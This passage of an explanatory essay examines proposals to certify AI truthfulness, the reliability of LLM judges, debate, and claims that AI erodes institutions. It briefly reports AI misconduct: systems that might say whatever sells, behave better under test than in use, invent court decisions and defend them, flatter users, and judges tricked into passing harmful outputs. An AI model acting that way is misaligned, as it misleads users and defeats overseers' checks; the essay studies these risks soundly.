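The gain depends on the software using different evidence from the supervisor. In the Commission's example, the supervisor notices that a student keeps looking away or types strangely, and the AI then reports unusual keystrokes. If both are reacting to the same typing, the AI's report adds very little. The photo line-up in Robert Dillon's case had the same weakness.

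A lecturer who pastes a suspicious essay into a detector is in much the same position as the judges who paid for a verdict, who accepted a "lie" verdict about 85 per cent of the time. If the lecturer also runs the inquiry, it may do little more than confirm the score. A second examiner who knows neither the score nor the lecturer's opinion could question the student instead. To keep the examiner from assuming guilt, the university could have them also question some students whose essays the detector had not flagged.

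## A proposal to certify AI systems as truthful, and the use of AI as judge

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that independent bodies check whether an AI system's statements are true, whatever the system may believe. A lie detector, by contrast, is supposed to establish whether people believe what they say, which nobody can look up. The paper predates ChatGPT, and its main concern is later systems that could hold a personal conversation with each of millions of people. If a company trained such a system to sell products, the system might learn to say whatever increased sales, whether or not it was true.

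### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that states only what it believes, and a truthful system as one that states only, or almost only, what is true. Honesty would be harder to enforce, though it may seem the fairer requirement because nobody can avoid every mistake. An inspector would have to know what a system believes, and it is unclear whether a model like GPT-3 believes anything. A developer who wanted to get away with falsehoods could also deliberately make its system hard to interpret.

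A standard that requires only honesty also leaves a loophole. Suppose a sales system earns more by calling a product safe, and inspectors penalise it only for saying what it does not believe. Training may then push the system towards believing the product is safe, so that it passes the inspection and still misleads customers. A system with many parts may also mislead people without any one part being dishonest. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false.

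Certification would still include tests for honesty where possible. The drawback of a truthfulness standard is that somebody has to decide what is true, and most objections to the proposal start from this problem.

### Negligent falsehoods

Because no system can be right every time, the proposed standard forbids only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, but this standard does not. It also allows true statements that mislead. ChatGPT's answer about extreme weather in the broadcasters' test would pass, because it misled only by omission.

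Evans and colleagues describe two ways to decide whether a falsehood was negligent. Evaluators could check whether almost all similar systems would have given a more truthful answer in the same situation. Or they could score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, using everything known at the time of scoring, and have a benchmark group of AI systems score it too. The statement counts as negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. The table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.5, and assumes that the benchmark systems have only the evidence available when the statement was made.

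| Statement | Evaluators' score | Benchmark score | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Francis is the current pope" (late May 2025) | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| "A high minimum wage does not reduce employment" | 0.4 | 0.45 | Yes |
| The same claim, with a note that many people read the evidence differently | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| "An enlarged thymus causes sudden infant death" (when doctors believed it) | 0.02 | 0.9 | No |

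The statement about the pope is a plain error. Francis had died in April, and a system with web search could have found that out. An evaluator who compared the assistant with similar systems might still excuse the error, because three of the four assistants in the broadcasters' test made it. Evans and colleagues foresee this problem where systems have similar incentives, and suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison.

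Economists disagree about the minimum wage, and the evaluators would not have to decide who is right. They would penalise the system for sounding more certain than the evidence allows. It could still make the same claim if it added a suitable caveat.

The mistaken belief about the thymus was based on measurements that nearly everyone accepted. If AI systems had existed then, one that repeated the belief would have been wrong but not negligent, because no system could have been expected to avoid the mistake.

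### Tests before release and rulings afterwards

A certification body would test a system before release, estimating how often it states negligent falsehoods and searching for the worst ones it can produce. Rare errors take many questions to find. If a system states one falsehood per 1,000 answers, a tester who asks 3,000 questions still has about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. The questions must also resemble those that users will ask, and the system must not behave better under test than in use. Evans and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning. The certifier must also make sure that the company releases the system that passed.

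According to the proposal, probably no system could avoid every falsehood. It therefore suggests a weaker requirement, that a system should never defend a mistake with another falsehood. A certifier could test this with follow-up questions. ChatGPT would have failed this test in the *Mata* case, where it invented court decisions and then wrote excerpts from them.

After a system is released, an adjudication body would judge the statements that people challenge. It could use cheap software for most complaints and panels of experts for the difficult ones. Adjudicators see a system's statements to real users, whereas certifiers can only simulate those conversations. But people who believe a falsehood have no reason to report it, so adjudicators who waited for complaints would miss the most convincing falsehoods. To partly address this, the proposal suggests that evaluators also search a new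 system's first few hundred conversations, if the users consent.

### When the evaluator is wrong

The standard excuses a system that shares a mistaken consensus and penalises one that confidently contradicts it, as the thymus example shows. Suppose an AI system of the time had flatly stated that large thymuses were harmless. The evaluators and the benchmark systems would all have learned the same anatomy, so both would have given this true statement a low score.

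The harm grows if developers train their systems to satisfy the evaluator. Evans and colleagues propose training on careful human judgements of truth, but they point out that people may label a false statement true out of malice or because it is hard to assess. In an invented example, an evaluator marks a system's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and is wrong about 50 of the questions. The system initially answers 900 correctly, including 30 of those 50. Training then makes it agree with the evaluator on every question, including those 50.

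| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 900 | 950 |
| Answers the evaluator marks right | 890 | 1,000 |
| Disagreements between system and evaluator | 110 | 0 |

The system has improved, but 50 of its answers are wrong despite its perfect mark. Before training, anyone who looked into the 110 disagreements would have found 30 in which the evaluator was wrong, but now there are no disagreements to look into. A user who asks another certified system will get the same wrong answers if its developer trained it in the same way.

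An evaluator is captured when a government, company or political movement gains control of it. Its errors then serve the interests of whoever controls it, and training instils them in AI systems just as effectively. Evans and colleagues describe how politicians might appoint sympathetic judges in a disputed field, whose rulings would become precedents or shape the AI systems that help with later rulings. As with Grok's public verdicts, a bias on a few subjects would barely show in a system's average score.

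### The proposed safeguards

The main safeguard is that a system could express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, so people who ask about a minority view could still hear it. The system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that users dislike constant caveats. A developer can avoid both the caveat and the penalty by training a system never to raise the view. If the evaluator is wrong, the caveat can also make readers doubt a true statement.

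Evaluators would also treat many of their rulings as provisional, reconsider them when evidence changes, and publish their reasons in at least some cases. Reconsidering rulings is a good remedy for honest mistakes, as long as somebody is still looking for evidence. It is much weaker against capture, because the captured body would be reviewing its own rulings. Published reasons would help more against capture, since outsiders could compare them with the evidence.

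Having several evaluators makes it harder for one group to control them all, but it also gives that group more bodies to try to capture. The risk depends on how their rulings are combined. Suppose there are three bodies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of capture. If a statement needs approval from all three, the chance that a captured body can block it is 27 per cent. If it needs two approvals, the chance that captured bodies can block it falls to 2.8 per cent. If it needs only one, a developer can go to the most lenient body.

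Evans and colleagues also consider decentralised evaluation, in which many scattered people contribute, as in Wikipedia or prediction markets. Such a group is hard to capture, but whoever runs the system still sets its rules, as X does for Community Notes.

Finally, the standards would apply only to AI systems and would aim mainly at severe falsehoods that any well-informed person would recognise. This focus on severe falsehoods is probably the most useful safeguard, because a captured evaluator would attract more attention by calling a widely held opinion an obvious falsehood than by quietly adjusting scores on technical questions. But the safeguard cannot protect a true view that nearly all well-informed people reject, as the thymus example shows.

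### Language models as judges

Checking statements by hand is slow, as the journalists found when they graded chatbots' answers about the news. Evans and colleagues therefore expect AI to do part of the evaluation. Researchers already use LLMs to mark other models' answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge.

These judges do well when somebody supplies the right answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on 98 to 100 per cent of answers, depending on the type of factual question. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where the judge was given official answers to questions about statutes, agreement was 88.3 per cent. Nearly all the disagreements came from the judge being too strict. It rejected 15 per cent of the answers that the human raters accepted, sometimes because they were accurate but lacked detail, and accepted only about 3 per cent of those the raters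 rejected. A certifier who used this judge would miss few false answers, but more than a quarter of the answers the judge marked wrong would be right.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often fail to mark by a supplied answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In its tests, researchers swapped the right answer for a different one and told the judge to mark by it. These swapped answers were artificial, but a correct answer can also conflict with a model's training if the facts have since changed, for example because a pope has died.

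Without such help, LLMs are much less reliable at judging claims. In the PolitiFact test by DeVerna and colleagues, web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models selected PolitiFact summaries more than tripled their average score on a measure that weights each type of verdict equally. Their performance therefore depended mostly on having the right evidence, which human fact-checkers had already found.

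LLM judges are also weaker when the task calls for expertise. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 AI-written appeal judgments that an LLM had also scored. The correlation between their scores and the LLM's was 0.77 for the consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for factual consistency, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper calls the agreement robust, which seems too strong a word for the factual consistency scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that an LLM's marks on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of human examiners.

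### Bias and overconfidence

An LLM judge can be swayed by features unrelated to truth. Researchers have studied whether judges favour their own answers, longer ones or those in a particular position. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which simple changes to a prompt led a model to misclassify up to 100 per cent of harmful outputs as harmless. A developer who wants to pass a certification test could look for such changes.

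These mistakes would matter less if judges' confidence matched their accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) points out that an institution could then automate the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to people. But *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o mostly reported 90 to 100 per cent confidence and were right much less often. The average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy was 39 to 47 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. With a judge like this, an institution that sent people only the verdicts with less than 90 per cent confidence would send them very few.

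Researchers can correct an AI judge's stated confidence by comparing it with the judge's results on questions whose answers they know. If the judge is right 60 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence, they could relabel its 95s as 60s. But the correction may fail on a different subject, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports that the earlier studies it reviews had not tested whether such corrections carry over. An evaluator of answers about the news therefore shouldn't assume that a correction worked out on exam questions will hold.

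### Why two judges may be little better than one

An obvious remedy is a second judge. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of false statements, and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. But if they tend to miss the same ones, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

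| Correlation | Missed by both, of 1,000 false statements | First checker's 100 misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Pairing an AI checker with a less accurate person can therefore catch more false statements than pairing it with a second AI. Suppose the AI misses 10 per cent of false statements and the person misses 30 per cent, but the person's misses are independent of the AI's. Together they miss 3 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for two such AIs whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

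Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two mediocre AI judges with two good ones would therefore reduce errors but could make the remaining ones more alike.

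The 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues measured is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of ρ, because the formula concerns how often both checkers are wrong about the same item. Some of the agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair's agreement with that of other models on the same question. This helps to explain the agreement, but both judges still accept the tempting falsehood.

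A judge that marks by its own knowledge will accept wrong answers that it shares with the model it is testing. Suppose a model gets 300 questions wrong and the judge is also wrong on 200 of them. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those 200, the judge will mark 120 false answers as true. It will also mark down right answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that LLM judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. A certifier that uses an older model as its judge might therefore give its lowest marks to the best new system.

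Larger panels do not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, which the paper treats as evidence that the group "knows" the answer. This evidence is weak, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

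### Debate between models

Some researchers would use AI to help people judge instead of leaving the verdict to a model. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope the debaters will expose each other's falsehoods. Two studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only about half the time.

| Study | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
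|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. After a debate, both groups were right about 70 per cent of the time. A single adviser lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent, mainly because wrong advisers talked many of them out of right answers.

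The comparison is unfair to the single adviser, since few people would consult one that was wrong half the time. The paper's detailed results show that people were right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If these rates held for a more reliable adviser, people would do about as well with one that was right 70 per cent of the time as with a debate. With one that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be right in about 79 per cent of sessions. Debate therefore looks most useful for claims on which nobody can be confident that a single AI system is right.

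Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. But always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after a debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar scientific topics and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief. The debate group improved by 16 points but was still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. It had started 10 points below the group with a single adviser, which left it more room to improve. In the larger sample of people who read debates, those who were at least 85 per cent confident afterwards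 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the whole sample.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. AI judges do not always do worse than humans. Rahman and colleagues had earlier found that AI judges with human-like personas outperformed the human participants in their study, by 78.5 to 70.1 per cent.

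Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 per cent, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Mixing models can therefore help, even though different models share many errors.

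### Where AI judges can be checked

Supporters of AI evaluators have a reasonable case. A model can assess thousands of statements in the time a person needs for one, which matters when AI systems produce millions of them. It can apply the same written standard to every company without getting tired. It can also give reasons for each verdict, whereas a human rater may record only a score.

Each of these advantages has a limit. A consistent judge repeats its mistakes as well as its good decisions. Its reasons help if they cite a document that somebody can open, but fluent reasons alone are poor evidence because a judge's output often looks plausible even when it is wrong. Scale is the most secure advantage, provided that people check a random sample of verdicts. If they check only the verdicts the judge marks as uncertain, they will miss its confident mistakes.

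Such checks work for claims whose answer does not depend on the judge, such as whether a court decision exists and contains a quotation, who holds an office, what a statute says, or whether a sum is right. The sample should include facts that changed after the judge's training. On questions of expertise, people can compare the judge with specialists, but the comparison can only be as precise as the specialists' agreement with one another. On a contested question such as the minimum wage, people can check whether a system accurately reported a survey of economists, but not which economists are right.

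Debate is meant to eventually help with the hardest claims, those that no human can assess. But to measure whether it works, researchers have to use claims whose answers somebody already knows.

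## The argument that AI weakens institutions even when it works

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the design of current AI systems degrades courts, universities and the press and will probably destroy them. The UC Law Journal published the article in 2026. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they believe AI does this damage mostly while working exactly as intended. Hartzog and Silbey therefore reject the assumption that institutions would benefit from AI if it made fewer mistakes, which underlies remedies such as a second judge or a stricter check on citations.

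### The argument step by step

In a draft of the article, Hartzog and Silbey define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as law, medicine or education. On this definition, courts and hospitals are organisations that put those norms into practice. An institution lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. That belief depends on expertise that staff build up and pass on, decisions that somebody must answer for, and relationships in which people learn to disagree and still cooperate.

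Hartzog and Silbey think that AI's "affordances" erode each of the three supports. Affordances are the properties of an object that suggest how to use it, as the shape of a coffee mug suggests lifting it to the mouth.

According to this argument, AI undermines expertise whether its output is right or wrong. When the output seems good enough, managers have a financial reason to replace staff, so fewer people practise the work or teach it to a successor. When the output is wrong, staff spend time correcting it, or the mistake spreads.

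AI also removes the moments when someone would have stopped to reflect or object. If software decides which medical bills an insurer pays, a patient may learn that their costs have risen but not whether there was a good reason. Staff cannot question or improve a rule they cannot see. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI has nothing at stake, so it cannot show moral courage. Their example of such courage is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to pass on a computer's false warning of an American missile attack.

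Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. Chatbots flatter users and adapt to them, so people get less practice dealing with those who disagree. The draft cites a survey about "workslop", meaning AI output that creates extra work for the colleague who receives it. Among recipients, 54 per cent came to see the sender as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy.

Hartzog and Silbey apply this argument to courts, universities, journalism and democracy. They argue that a court that cannot explain why it imposed a sentence is using force arbitrarily. Students who leave the thinking to a chatbot do not learn, and they lose faith in professors who do the same. Easily produced AI text makes careful journalism harder to find, and readers who are used to flattery ignore unwelcome news. They think democracy needs citizens who are used to solving problems together.

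### Evidence and definition

Some of these steps are claims that researchers could test, while others depend on what Hartzog and Silbey mean by an institution.

| Step in the argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Institutions depend on expertise, accountable decisions and relationships | Mostly a definition, drawn from sociology |
| AI makes professionals less skilled | Empirical |
| AI hides reasons and removes chances to object | Empirical, and different for each system |
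| AI cannot show courage or take intellectual risks | Conceptual, since it depends on what counts as agency |
| AI isolates people from one another | Empirical |
| Organisations will not use AI with restraint | Empirical, a prediction about money and human nature |

Whether AI has weakened an institution depends on the definition used. A benefits office might have software that pays every claimant the right amount within a day. Judged by results, the office would have improved, but Hartzog and Silbey could still say that it had weakened, because its staff no longer knew how to assess a claim and never spoke to a claimant. They may be right that such an office would struggle when the law or the economy changed, but that prediction needs its own evidence.

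The premise about expertise is hard to refute as they state it. If accurate and inaccurate AI both do harm, no measurement of accuracy can count against the thesis. They also write that deploying AI immediately gives an institution "a half-life" but do not say how long it is, so an institution that thrived with AI for ten years would not prove them wrong.

Their evidence for the premise about decisions is mixed. A footnote in the draft states that AI falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents of fraud, but the tax authority made the accusations, and its model only helped choose which applications to check. Robodebt does show an agency ignoring objections on a huge scale, but the agency used a rule simple enough to apply by hand, so the case also shows that an institution can ignore objections without using AI.

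In their draft, Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who think AI could make bureaucracies more transparent. Schmitz and Bryson would require clear human accountability and staff who can verify that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save money or time weaken such safeguards. Robert Dillon's case supports their reply, because Jacksonville Beach's written rules on face recognition did not protect him. Amsterdam is a counterexample, because the city tested its welfare model for bias and then abandoned it.

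Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of today's chatbots, admires the article but asks in *How Generative AI is destroying society* for the word "Generative" in its title, because he thinks its criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible AI. Adding the word would exclude part of the argument, because Hartzog and Silbey explicitly include face recognition and automated decisions. Their examples about bail and insurance do not require a system that generates text.

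### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In the abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, he argues that they implicitly compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, such as universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that guarantee accountability. Real institutions often fail people. Comparing AI with the ideal makes every use of it look like a loss, and makes it easy to miss the cases in which AI would reduce an existing failure.

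Perlman's best example is access to law. In a passage quoted by Paul Horwitz in Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, he points out that comparing imperfect AI help with a competent lawyer is very different from comparing it with no help. Many people cannot afford a lawyer. A tenant who answers an eviction claim with a chatbot's help may make mistakes, but one who files nothing may lose automatically. The same reasoning applies to slow institutions. Software that safely sped up the Dutch compensation committee, for example, would have helped the families waiting on the committee.

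The people who have most to gain from a chatbot's legal help are also poorly placed to notice when it is wrong. People representing themselves make up more than half of the American entries in Charlotin's list, though the list can't be used to count how many others filed a better document with a chatbot's help than they could have written alone. To find out, researchers could offer a chatbot to a random half of the people whom a legal aid office turns away, and compare how the two groups' cases end.

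Another reply is that institutions adapt to new technology. Horwitz mentions newspapers' move from typewriters and typesetting machines to computers, but thinks this comparison misses the article's main concern, the roles and relationships inside an institution. Some institutions have recently adapted to AI too. Judge Neals banned his clerks from drafting opinions with it, and Detroit's police now need independent evidence in addition to a face-recognition match to get a warrant.

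Hartzog and Silbey have a good answer to these examples. The judge and the police changed their rules after conspicuous errors, but much of the harm Hartzog and Silbey describe would happen while everything seems to be going well. A trainee who never learns to read a scan unaided causes no scandal as long as the software works. An institution can adapt to that kind of loss only if somebody measures it.

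Horwitz doubts the draft's history more than its forecast. He argues that commitment to institutional roles was fading before chatbots existed, and cites the 2020 staff revolt at the New York Times, after which the publisher dismissed the editor of the opinion pages. He compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house that is already on fire. Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, on which the draft relies, supports him by dating the decline of American community life from the 1960s. AI could still make the decline worse, but any measurement of its effect has to separate it from the trend that preceded it.

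He also suggests that the two sides differ about how to handle risk. Perlman wants to weigh costs and benefits for each use of AI, whereas Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution because the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. Their remedies are milder than that reading implies. They call for less inequality, more local action and bans on some practices, such as face-recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. None of this would stop a hospital from buying an accurate diagnostic tool, even though such a tool is part of the danger on their argument. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss this mismatch on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, along with the case for building tools for a particular institution instead of deploying general-purpose AI.

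### Polyps that doctors missed without AI

The easiest premise to test is that accurate AI makes professionals less skilled. Hartzog and Silbey's draft relies partly on a survey of knowledge workers who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Self-reports are weak evidence about skill, but a study of doctors has since measured performance directly.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen.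 From then on, the appointment date determined whether it was switched on, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

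| Examinations without AI | Before introduction (795 patients) | After introduction (648 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients found to have cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Median age | 62 | 59 |
| Men | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell in all four clinics, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, and the differences in the number of adenomas and cancers could be due to chance. The study suggests that doctors missed some smaller or less dangerous growths, but does not show that they missed cancers.

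The study's design cannot quite establish deskilling, although Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of it, according to Healthcare in Europe. The patients differed between the two periods, though partly in ways that cancel out, since younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. They could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them. The study had no comparison clinic without AI over the same months, so other changes that winter, including the COVID-19 pandemic, could have contributed to the drop.

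Workload is the most obvious alternative explanation. The records that met the study's criteria include 795 colonoscopies before AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with or without AI. The second figure excludes the first 100 at each clinic, so the real increase was probably larger. Doctors who had many more patients to examine may have been more tired or hurried.

The fall may reflect complacency rather than deskilling, even if AI caused it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have grown used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen and searched less carefully without it. Complacency might wear off once the AI was gone, whereas lost skill would take retraining to restore.

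How much the fall matters to a hospital depends on how often its doctors work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI added that much to the lowered Polish rate of 22.4 per cent without AI, doctors using it would find adenomas in 30.5 per cent of patients. A clinic would then need to use AI in about three quarters of its examinations to match its old rate of 28.4 per cent. A clinic that always used AI would do slightly better than before, but its rate would drop to 22.4 per cent whenever the system failed.

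More seriously, doctors might become less able to oversee the AI. A doctor who searches less carefully when the AI has marked nothing on the screen may also be less likely to notice what it has missed. The study did not test this. It also did not include trainees who had learned the procedure with AI from the start, although Hartzog and Silbey worry most about knowledge that one generation fails to pass to the next. To study that, a hospital network could introduce AI at its teaching clinics in a random order and regularly test how all its trainees perform without AI.

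### When competent-looking judgement is cheap

Lauri Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu in Finland, expects AI to weaken institutions even when it works. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost, including peer reviews, legal briefs and medical diagnoses. This challenges a common argument among economists that AI makes prediction cheap while human judgement stays scarce. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgement that people can trust, so AI competes with them.

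He lists four things that become scarce as a result. One is verification, because a polished text is no longer a sign that a competent person vouches for it. Another is legitimacy, the authority that people grant an institution's decisions. It grows when those decisions prove sound and shrinks when the institution approves work that nobody has checked. The third is provenance, a record of which people, models and data produced a judgement. The fourth is "integration capacity", the amount of AI judgement a community will accept before it stops trusting the institution that uses it.

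Lovén (2026) sharpens the claim in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, calling what AI produces a counterfeit of judgement. In an invented example, a journal's reviewers can check 100 papers a month. Before AI, the journal receives 100 a month, 40 of them sound, and publishes those 40. With AI, researchers submit 400 a month, 60 of them sound, and all 400 are equally well written. If the reviewers check 100 at random, they can expect to find about 15 sound ones. Scientists have produced more sound papers, but the journal publishes fewer and has 300 waiting for review.

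TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026) reports that Perlman shared a law review article that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had written in less than an hour. He had asked the model for a groundbreaking theory that would attract the most selective law reviews. An editor would probably need much longer to check whether the theory was new and the citations accurate.

AI can also help with the checking. Lovén proposes that software check simple matters, such as whether the numbers agree and the citations exist, while people judge whether a result is interesting and well framed. If software could reject 250 of the 340 unsound papers in the example, 150 papers would remain, 60 of them sound, and the reviewers would again find about 40 sound papers among the 100 they checked.

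Hartzog and Silbey argue that much of the damage happens inside an institution, as its members hand over their work to AI. A court whose judges and clerks never used AI would keep its expertise, but on Lovén's account it would still be in trouble, because lawyers could flood it with plausible filings and the public could get plausible rulings elsewhere. They also disagree about whether institutions can recover. Hartzog and Silbey call AI a "poison pill" even when people use it as well as possible. Lovén thinks a community's tolerance for AI can grow if verification accompanies each use. He wants journals and conferences to pool that work, and funders to help pay for it.

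Lovén's evidence shows that institutions are under strain more clearly than it shows that AI is the cause. He cites an estimate that AI had substantially altered 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of reviews at recent AI conferences, but this measures how often reviewers use AI, not whether their reviews got worse. He says reviewers at such conferences were inconsistent before language models arrived. He also reports that when one journal issue was checked, only one of 14 articles with an open-data badge could be fully reproduced. The badge was a poor guide to whether anyone had verified the results, but AI may have had nothing to do with that. He also accepts that AI competes with institutions only if people come to treat its output as real judgement.

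### Observations that would test the thesis

Several measurements could distinguish a real decline in institutions from a persuasive account of one. The last column lists some existing figures, none of which isolates AI's effect on an institution.

| Measurement | Result that would support the thesis | Result that would count against it | Existing figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that reviewers reverse | Rises in offices that use AI, compared with similar offices that do not | Stays level or falls | Tribunal rulings against Robodebt, which did not use AI |
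| Backlogs | Grow as staff correct AI's errors or check AI-written filings | Shrink without more reversals | The queue of Dutch compensation claims |
| Public trust | Falls faster where organisations adopt AI | Falls equally fast elsewhere | The Reuters Institute's surveys of trust in news |
| Skills without AI | Trainees who learned with AI do worse | They do as well as earlier trainees | The Polish study, which covers experienced doctors |

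Reversal rates can be misleading if they come only from appeals. Suppose an office makes 500 wrong decisions a year, and 200 of the people affected appeal and win. The office then adopts AI and stops giving clear reasons. It still makes 500 wrong decisions, but only 50 people see grounds to appeal, and all of them win. Reversals fall by three quarters, although the office is no more accurate and its decisions are harder to challenge. Independent reviewers should therefore decide a random sample of cases again, including those nobody appealed.

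Lovén suggests measures closer to his own argument, such as how often members of a community dissent and how many choose a human-only review when a journal offers one. As far as he knows, nobody yet collects these figures systematically.

A test of skills could show that Hartzog and Silbey are right about expertise without settling their dispute with Perlman. Suppose junior caseworkers who trained with AI decide fewer cases correctly when it is switched off, but claimants get faster and more accurate decisions when it is on. Perlman would weigh the loss against the gain. Hartzog and Silbey would answer that an office whose staff cannot do the work unaided has nobody who can tell when the software is wrong. Reviewers could test that too by planting known errors in the software's output and counting how many each generation of caseworkers catches.
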